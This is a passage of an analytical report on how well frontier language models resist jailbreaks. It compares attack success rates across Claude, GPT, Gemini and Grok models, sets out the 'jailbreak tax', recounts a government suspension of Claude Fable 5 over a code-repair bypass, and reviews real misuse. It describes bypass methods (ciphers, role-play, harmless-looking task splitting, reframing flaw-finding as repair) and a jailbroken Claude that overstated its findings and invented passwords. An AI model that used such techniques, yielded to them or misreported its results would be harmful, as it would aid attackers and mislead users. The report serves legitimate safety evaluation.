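This repair shows that a developer can quickly restore a refusal once somebody reports that it has gone. But a perfect score on the benchmark that exposed the failure is weak evidence that the model will refuse similar requests outside it. Versions with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would not have noticed the change. SecureBio still wants the model itself to refuse, because attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

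Resistance in OpenAI's flagship models was flat from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra, and slipped during the development of GPT-6.2. Changes in training explain this pattern more easily than better reasoning does. If better reasoning were the main cause of Astra's September gain, a newer model would probably not have lost some of that gain two months later.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

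For Anthropic's models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is the largest outside comparison. It is by Nicola Franco, who heads a security lab at AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and it covers Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, but not the later Fable 5.2. Franco collected 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects ranging from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation, and used an uncensored open-weight model to attack the Claude models with them. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

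Three kinds of attack matter most for the comparison. In static disguise, the attacker puts a request into a fixed form, such as a cipher or a stock role-play. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once to make it sound acceptable, without seeing how the target model responds. In adaptive search, the attacker tries many versions and uses the model's replies to choose the next ones.

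| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguise, success in all attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Adaptive search, success in all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, success in answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, success in all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One-shot persuasion, success in answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
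| Search and persuasion attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Franco made almost 47,000 attempts with static disguises on each of the two older models, and 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. The best-known disguises, including the encoded text that often got past GPT-4 in 2023, almost never work on these two models.

Adaptive search did much better, even though researchers had also published its search and persuasion methods by 2024, leaving Anthropic plenty of time to train against them. But the models had not seen the particular prompts, which the attacking model wrote from scratch. The contrast suggests that training has taught these models to recognize a fixed set of disguises more thoroughly than to refuse a harmful request in any wording.

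#### Which denominator to use

Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the search and persuasion attempts, but Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% and returned nothing to the rest. A blank reply is a failure for the attacker, so the success rates across all attempts show how well an attack works in practice. Franco also calculated how often attacks succeeded when the model replied. By that measure, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search almost disappears.

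Franco concludes that Fable 5 scores better against adaptive search mostly because it often doesn't reply. That may be right, but the rates for answered attempts aren't directly comparable, because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 didn't reply to plainly harmful prompts, the ones it did answer would be more deceptive, and a similar attack success rate on those harder prompts would make it the more robust model.

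It is also unclear what produced the blank replies. Franco counts them as the model declining to engage, but models usually refuse in words, so some of the blanks may have come from Anthropic's filters. Franco did not try to reproduce the filters and monitoring of a finished product, and expects they would lower the success rates. But Franco reached the models through a commercial gateway, where a provider's own filters can still operate. Fable 5's low rates may therefore partly reflect filters rather than the model itself.

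#### Fable 5.1 and the change of attacker

The three models differ far more in their resistance to persuasion than in their resistance to search. Persuasion worked on 33 of the 7,826 requests to Fable 5 and on 597 of the same requests to Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, the newest model, a single rewritten prompt worked nearly as well as a full search. Across both methods, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, so the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 did not carry over to Fable 5.1.

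Fable 5.1's results may reflect a change of attacker, since Franco tested it some months after the first two models. Those models faced a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, while Fable 5.1 faced a newer Qwen3.8 with 27 billion. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both methods, and puts the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on answered searches at "exactly zero". This is a mistake, as the study's own rates are 9.7% and 12.1%. The gap on persuasion is still much larger, but a better attacker may matter more there, because a one-shot attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one prompt, while a search allows several attempts.

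Franco's other argument is better. The success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker can't explain that drop, so at least some of the differences between the models must be real. Franco regards the direction of the overall change as sound and its size as uncertain, which seems fair for persuasion. The evidence that resistance to adaptive search declined is weaker, though a flaw in that comparison could be hiding a decline. In the searches against Fable 5.1, the attacking model scored its own progress, and the judges later confirmed 94% of the successes it flagged, compared with 60% for Fable 5. It may have missed successes that were less clear.

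The result for Fable 5.1 also depends a little on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 (10.4% to 9.9%), but if all five must agree, Fable 5.1 does about three times as badly as Opus 4.8 (4.1% to 1.4%). No person has checked the judgments at scale. Franco read a sample of the answers Fable 5.1 gave under persuasion, and about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational preamble and then supplied the content anyway.

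Results also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.8 did worst in technical areas, where attacks succeeded in 26.7% of phishing and ransomware attempts and 21.9% of exploit-development attempts. Both Fable models were at or near zero in those areas. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and also did badly on white-collar crime. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Anthropic had given Fable 5 heavy safeguards against cyberattacks, so progress there is to be expected. Judging Fable 5.1 by its average or its malware results alone would mislead a company, because the model resists requests for malware well but is easily persuaded elsewhere.

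Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. "Reliably" is too strong, because each model withstood more than nine in ten of all attack attempts. But the study does count against the view that each new model is harder to coerce than the last. Fable 5.1 might be easier to persuade than an earlier version, and customers could not have known that from the version number.

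### How small chances add up

A success rate below 10% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
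| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries is more likely than not to succeed. Halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves a 39% chance. To keep the attacker's overall chance at about 1%, the developer has to cut the rate per attempt to 0.01%, a hundredfold reduction.

The formula is easy to misuse because "attempt" means different things in different studies. In Franco's figures for adaptive search, one attempt is a whole search of many prompts. Putting 8.5% into the formula as if it were the success rate of a single prompt would greatly overstate the danger.

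The assumption that attempts are independent is the more serious problem, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks a request at random and tries it 100 times then has a 43% chance of success, not the 63% that independence would imply. In the extreme case, where 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't improve the attacker's chance.

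Franco's results suggest that some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. The adaptive searches ran for up to three rounds, and slightly more than half of the successes came in the first round for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If every request had the same small chance of success in each round, only about a third would have come in the first. Attacks on some requests succeeded almost immediately, and further rounds helped much less with the others. Franco takes this to mean that jailbreaks take little effort to find, which is true for the easy requests. The pattern is also good news for the developer, because someone who wants an answer to one particular hard request can't rely on repetition.

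Attempts may also not be independent because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. A study that stops after three rounds therefore can't rule out success after three hundred.

OpenAI's multi-turn tests avoid the formula by measuring the result of repeated attacks directly. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This does not assume that the attempts are independent, but it requires the grader to be right every time as well, a difficulty OpenAI acknowledged when it tested GPT-5.6. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would fail a test of 100 attempts 39% of the time. Some of the failures measured at large budgets may therefore be grading errors.

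### Models that do the attacking

Repeated attempts used to require a patient person. In Franco's study, models wrote all the attacks, in a campaign that took days and involved no human expert. The attacking models were uncensored, so they did not refuse to write jailbreaks. Although they were small enough to run on the institute's own hardware, they drew harmful answers from some of the most capable models in the world. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (Nature Communications, 2026) also describe capable models jailbreaking other models.

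An attacker therefore doesn't need a model as strong as the target, and a developer can't rely on having the more capable model for protection. Franco abandoned one adaptive method against Fable 5.1 because it cost too much to run across thousands of requests, but a criminal with only one request would pay far less.

Developers' own attackers also improve. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, improves by repeatedly playing against a defending model. The attack success rate on each new model therefore depends partly on whether attacks or defenses have improved more since the last one. A model could become much harder to jailbreak with last year's tools without becoming any harder to jailbreak with this year's.

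This makes it difficult to choose an attacker for comparing model generations. Using the same attacker each time shows whether the model has improved, but that attacker becomes less like the ones the model will meet. Franco switched because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available, which made the test of Fable 5.1 more realistic but the comparison with Fable 5 less reliable. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 as well would separate the effect of changing the attacker from the effect of changing the model, but Franco has not done this.

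## Whether a coerced model still gives dangerous help

Franco relied on other AI models to judge whether an answer was harmful. These models can label a confident, detailed answer harmful even when it is wrong, and it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. The jailbreak itself may also make the answer worse, for example by putting the question in a cipher that the model has to decode before working on the chemistry. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model complies separately from whether its help is any good.

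### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so they used questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They instructed some models to refuse these subjects and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those the models gave when nothing was forbidden.

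If B is the share of questions the model normally gets right, and J is the share it gets right among those it answers under the jailbreak, then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%, the share of its normal accuracy that it loses. The calculation leaves out questions the model still refuses, so a jailbreak that often fails to overcome refusals isn't mistaken for one that makes the model's answers less accurate.

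One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, cut a Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 91%, close to the study's largest drop of 92%. Some of this loss may have come from garbled questions, since Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version in which they told the second model not to change the question. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost, and the loss was about as large on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion.

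In 2025 this was mildly reassuring because it suggested that many published success rates overstated the danger, and might still do so for larger models.

### Anthropic's test of 28 jailbreaks

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise on much more capable models and got a different result (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and most of the 28 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, through its bounty program or at government institutes. The test questions came from five benchmarks in biology and other sciences and were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a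 determined attacker would.

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it was allowed to think for as long as possible. The table lists the benchmarks from least to most dependent on reasoning.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
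| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (practical virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA work) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

The average tax on Opus 4.6 is 7.7%, but it would be about 3.5% without CloningScenarios. Every model's normal score on that benchmark is a multiple of 1/33, so it seems to have only 33 questions, and a single question moves the score by three points. The 7.7% is therefore uncertain, and the typical loss was smaller.

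Zhu and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking, and its average jailbreak tax was 11.4%. On the four benchmarks other than CloningScenarios, extra thinking cut the tax from about 10% to 3.5%. On CloningScenarios, the tax rose because extra thinking raised the normal score much more than the jailbroken one.

Ciphers explain much of the difference between models. In transcripts from three of them, a model's accuracy closely tracked whether it had decoded the question, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers lowered Haiku's accuracy considerably but the larger models' accuracy only a little. A model that is better at decoding disguised questions can use that skill to refuse harmful ones, but it also gives better answers when it doesn't refuse.

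This conflicts with the 2025 finding that the tax is the same for larger models, but differences between the two studies might explain why. The most damaging attacks in 2025 rewrote the question, and even a more capable model can't recover information that the rewriting removed. A cipher keeps all the information, so a model that is better at decoding can recover it. All the Llama models were also weaker than the best Claude models of 2026. Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude. They expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but nobody has shown that it does.

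#### Longer work suffers more

Coerced models' scores fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing models' normal scores with and without reasoning first. Reasoning first raised scores by about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The tax, averaged over all the models, was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. They call the pattern suggestive because they tested very few benchmarks, only five, and these differ in other ways too.

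A small experiment with agents supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks. The larger drop may come from small errors compounding across steps. If a model never corrects its mistakes and gets each step right 92.4% of the time, it completes ten independent steps 45% of the time. At 87.3%, it completes them 26% of the time. A relative drop of under 6% in accuracy per step therefore produces a relative drop of 43% in the completion rate.

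The 40% figure is very rough. The researchers tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks to agents, and the ciphers were applied inconsistently, leaving between a quarter and three quarters of a typical transcript in plain language that a monitor could have read. A skilled attacker might lose less performance. For example, the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol reduced performance on cybersecurity tasks by only 0.7%.

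Average losses also matter less than the losses from jailbreaks that still work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method from AISI, got past them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and the three protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the loss was 2%. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better did no more damage to the answers, so in this case stronger filters did not push attackers toward jailbreaks that produce worse answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

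### What a smaller tax does to the value of a jailbreak

If capability reduces the jailbreak tax (the performance a model loses when jailbroken), an attacker who jailbreaks a more capable model benefits from both its greater ability and the smaller loss. On GPQA Diamond, a jailbroken Haiku 4.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and a jailbroken Opus 4.6 answered 87%. With Haiku's tax, Opus would have scored about 56%, so roughly a third of the improvement came from Opus's greater ability and two thirds from its smaller tax.

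On these figures, a developer would have to cut the success rate of jailbreaks by more than half between the two models just to keep the number of correct prohibited answers the same. Better reasoning may therefore not solve the problem, because even where it makes successful jailbreaks rarer, it makes the ones that still work more useful. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

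The calculation wrongly treats every correct answer as equally harmful. Nikolić and colleagues distinguished whether a jailbreak restores the model's normal ability from whether that ability is useful for the harmful task. Benchmarks like these test only the first. Somebody who wants to make a pathogen has to know what to ask, obtain materials, and do laboratory work that no multiple-choice question covers. Some of the answers may also be easy to find online.

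The multiple-choice format also makes the jailbroken model look more capable than it is. A model can get a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, but a request for a procedure gives it no choices to guess from. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model also saw the choices in plain text after working on the disguised question, which could have revealed the topic of a question it had decoded badly. On the other hand, a real attacker can ask follow-up questions and have the model check its work, so the benchmarks could also understate what a patient person would extract. Zhu and colleagues assume that performance losses on harmless biology carry over to harmful biology, which is plausible but which they did not test.

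The harm also depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere. In June 2026 this became the central issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Before Fable 5's public release on June 9, outside attackers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI had not found one either, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short period of testing.

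Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also raised concerns about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

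At 1 p.m. the next day, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. But an official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Willison, whose script tested the connection once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

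#### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who published an account of it. The researchers had collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts through a manual, multi-step process. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for targets.

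Moussouris did not think this was a bypass, because defenders make such requests every day. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its first statement, on June 12, it described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. When it later tested this, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic did not mention in its first statement. All eight models that Anthropic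 tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding easy flaws doesn't show whether the same approach would have got Fable 5 to find hard ones, the ability the safeguards were meant to withhold. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such ability and involved only routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration fits that description less well than the repairs do, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 list exploit development as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block.

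#### The government's reasons

The government has only partly explained its reasoning. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's argument, because if the government is worried about everything the model could do once its safeguards fail, the ordinary output from the first failure is not very reassuring.

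Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

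The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan describe months of conflict over military use of Anthropic's models, as well as officials' alarm that the company had given more organizations access to Mythos. They also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center had tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were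 extraordinarily strong. If so, the order seems unlikely to have been based on a technical judgment that the safeguards were weak.

On June 26 the government let a group of approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the Amazon technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which implies that the risk had changed, though Moussouris and Anthropic thought there had been little risk to begin with.

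The people in this dispute largely agreed on whether the model had complied, but they disagreed about how useful its compliance was to an attacker and had no shared way to measure that.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

In response to this problem, Anthropic developed a draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

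A reviewer scores the jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then adds the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to repair the safeguards, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has committed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

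The capability gain score depends partly on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model produces many false leads and an expert has to pick out the real ones, the score goes down, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. A jailbreak that makes the model's answers much worse would therefore tend to rate as less severe.

By Anthropic's reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report and a technique that adds no capability isn't scored further. A government that accepted the scale would have had little reason to act on that report alone. However, Anthropic, whose product was suspended, wrote the first draft of the scale and chose a test that its own case passes.

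The baseline is the most debatable part. A jailbreak's severity score falls as competitors release models with similar skills and weaker safeguards, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if every developer excuses its own jailbreaks by pointing to another developer's, attackers can get more and more help while each finding scores low. Falling scores also would not show that models had become harder to coerce.

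The capability gain score gives the most weight to help that speeds up experts. A jailbreak that only brought beginners up to the level of an ordinary criminal would score lower, though it might create many more attackers. The discoverability score is zero if a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential and reaches its maximum once the technique is public. The same jailbreak can therefore be rated more severe after somebody posts it.

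### Misuse outside the laboratory

Attackers have used jailbroken models in real operations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got past the model's safety training by role-playing as a legitimate security company and by giving the model tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

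The jailbroken model was useful but unreliable. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Models also make things up without a jailbreak, so these errors don't show how much accuracy the jailbreak removed. The case does show that attackers can benefit from a model that is frequently wrong if they can test its answers quickly. A hacker can test a password in seconds, but someone following bad instructions for growing a virus may lose weeks and may never learn which step was wrong. The same loss of accuracy therefore probably protects much better against biological misuse than against hacking.

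The account of the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, and outsiders can do little to check the 80% to 90% estimate. It is also unclear how much less the group would have achieved with ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic knows only about the misuse it detects, so reports like this can't establish how common such operations are.

Much of the misuse that companies report needs no jailbreak. Anthropic has described North Korean operatives with little programming skill who used Claude to get and keep engineering jobs at large American companies. They mostly needed ordinary help with code, which there is no reason for a model to refuse.

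## Why protection differs between developers, subjects and open-weight models

Someone who is refused prohibited help by one chatbot can try another company's, or download a model and run it themselves. So even if jailbreaks had stopped working on the best-protected models, people could still get help from less protected ones. How much that matters depends on how widely protection varies and how much capability people lose by switching.

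### Four flagship models under the same attacks

The clearest comparison between developers is FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests stated a harmful aim. The rest were technical questions chosen because the answers would have little legitimate use.

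All the attacks were static. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from a collection of mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester picked the combinations for another 500. To save money, the researchers tried each attack on eight requests per area, then 24, then all 72, and dropped it from an area if it succeeded on fewer than half the requests at either of the first two stages. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of an area's 72 requests.

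| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area when used on Grok 4.5, and nearly half were when used on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model.

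In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI described the difference in cost as more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares two kinds of estimate. The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, tests the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first that works. For such an attacker, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks. The gap is still at least 69-fold for Grok and 24-fold for Gemini. The figures cover only the fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

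Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models in *proprietary problems* and also found large differences between them. Attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% over several turns, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose by more than 54 percentage points. The rate fell for three Amazon models. A ranking based on one kind of attack, such as FAR.AI's, may therefore not hold for another.

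Developers also differ in how much they disclose. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their safeguards against misuse, while Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing. Grok's developer, then called xAI, had reported that even without filters, its models answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. But in FAR.AI's tests, when Timm and colleagues asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave prohibited help at least once on 15 of them, compared with one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Fable 5. These results don't directly refute xAI's claim, which concerned its own tests of earlier models.

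### What zero successes in 1,000 attempts show

If a share p of the attacks in a pool are universal, the chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so finding no universal attacks in 1,000 independent trials puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound.

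That is a low rate, but Timm and colleagues estimated that their techniques could form more than 100 million valid combinations. If 0.3% of these were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000 of them, and the test could still easily have missed them all. The true number may also be zero. The test does show that drawing attacks blindly from this pool is a poor way to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

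The bound also applies only to that pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but acknowledged that such attacks can work especially well on the most robust models. AISI's experts often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 that same month, although they had inside information, and a few hours of expert time usually costs far less than $14,200. That figure is therefore the estimated cost of one inefficient method, not the minimum an attacker would have to spend.

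Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models with no universal jailbreaks, had none either. FAR.AI's results therefore don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's protection improved between those generations.

FAR.AI's July results do not cover Gemini 4, which Google has released since. Gray Swan has tested one version, Gemini 4 Neon, and found it about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to break in a single attempt at chemical misuse. For biological misuse, the chances were 6.2% for Neon and 2.9% for Astra. Gray Swan counts individual breaks, not universal jailbreaks, so these rates can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found. They do show that the two companies' models still differed considerably in November.

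The spread was even wider in Gray Swan's public contest that month, in which 4,508 people attacked the models without knowing which was which. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Why biology is better defended

Protection can vary as much between subjects within one model as between companies. Davies reported in December 2025 that AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies thought the variation within a model helped explain why a model can look very robust in its developer's safety report even though people post toxic answers from it online soon after release. The developer and the people posting may be testing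 different subjects.

FAR.AI's data suggest that much of the difference comes from blocking requests before the model generates anything. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system did this when the request used no jailbreak. The table shows the average rate across the two kinds of request, and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two weaker models, calculated with the method that gives $14,200 for the stronger ones.

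| Area | Fable 5: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
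| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

All four companies filtered most biology requests, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of their models. Google filtered almost nothing outside biology, and its model was cheap to break in every other area. This strongly suggests that filtering requests accounts for much of the protection in biology. But filtering requests can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack seeking help with chemical weapons or explosives even though OpenAI's system rarely blocked those requests at the outset. Sol's training may have stopped those attacks, or OpenAI may have blocked the answers later, which these figures don't count. Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break on chemical weapons, although SpaceXAI filtered more requests there than in any other area except biology.

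Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request before Fable 5 could answer. Fable 5's perfect record is therefore evidence about Anthropic's product, but little evidence about whether the model itself would have refused.

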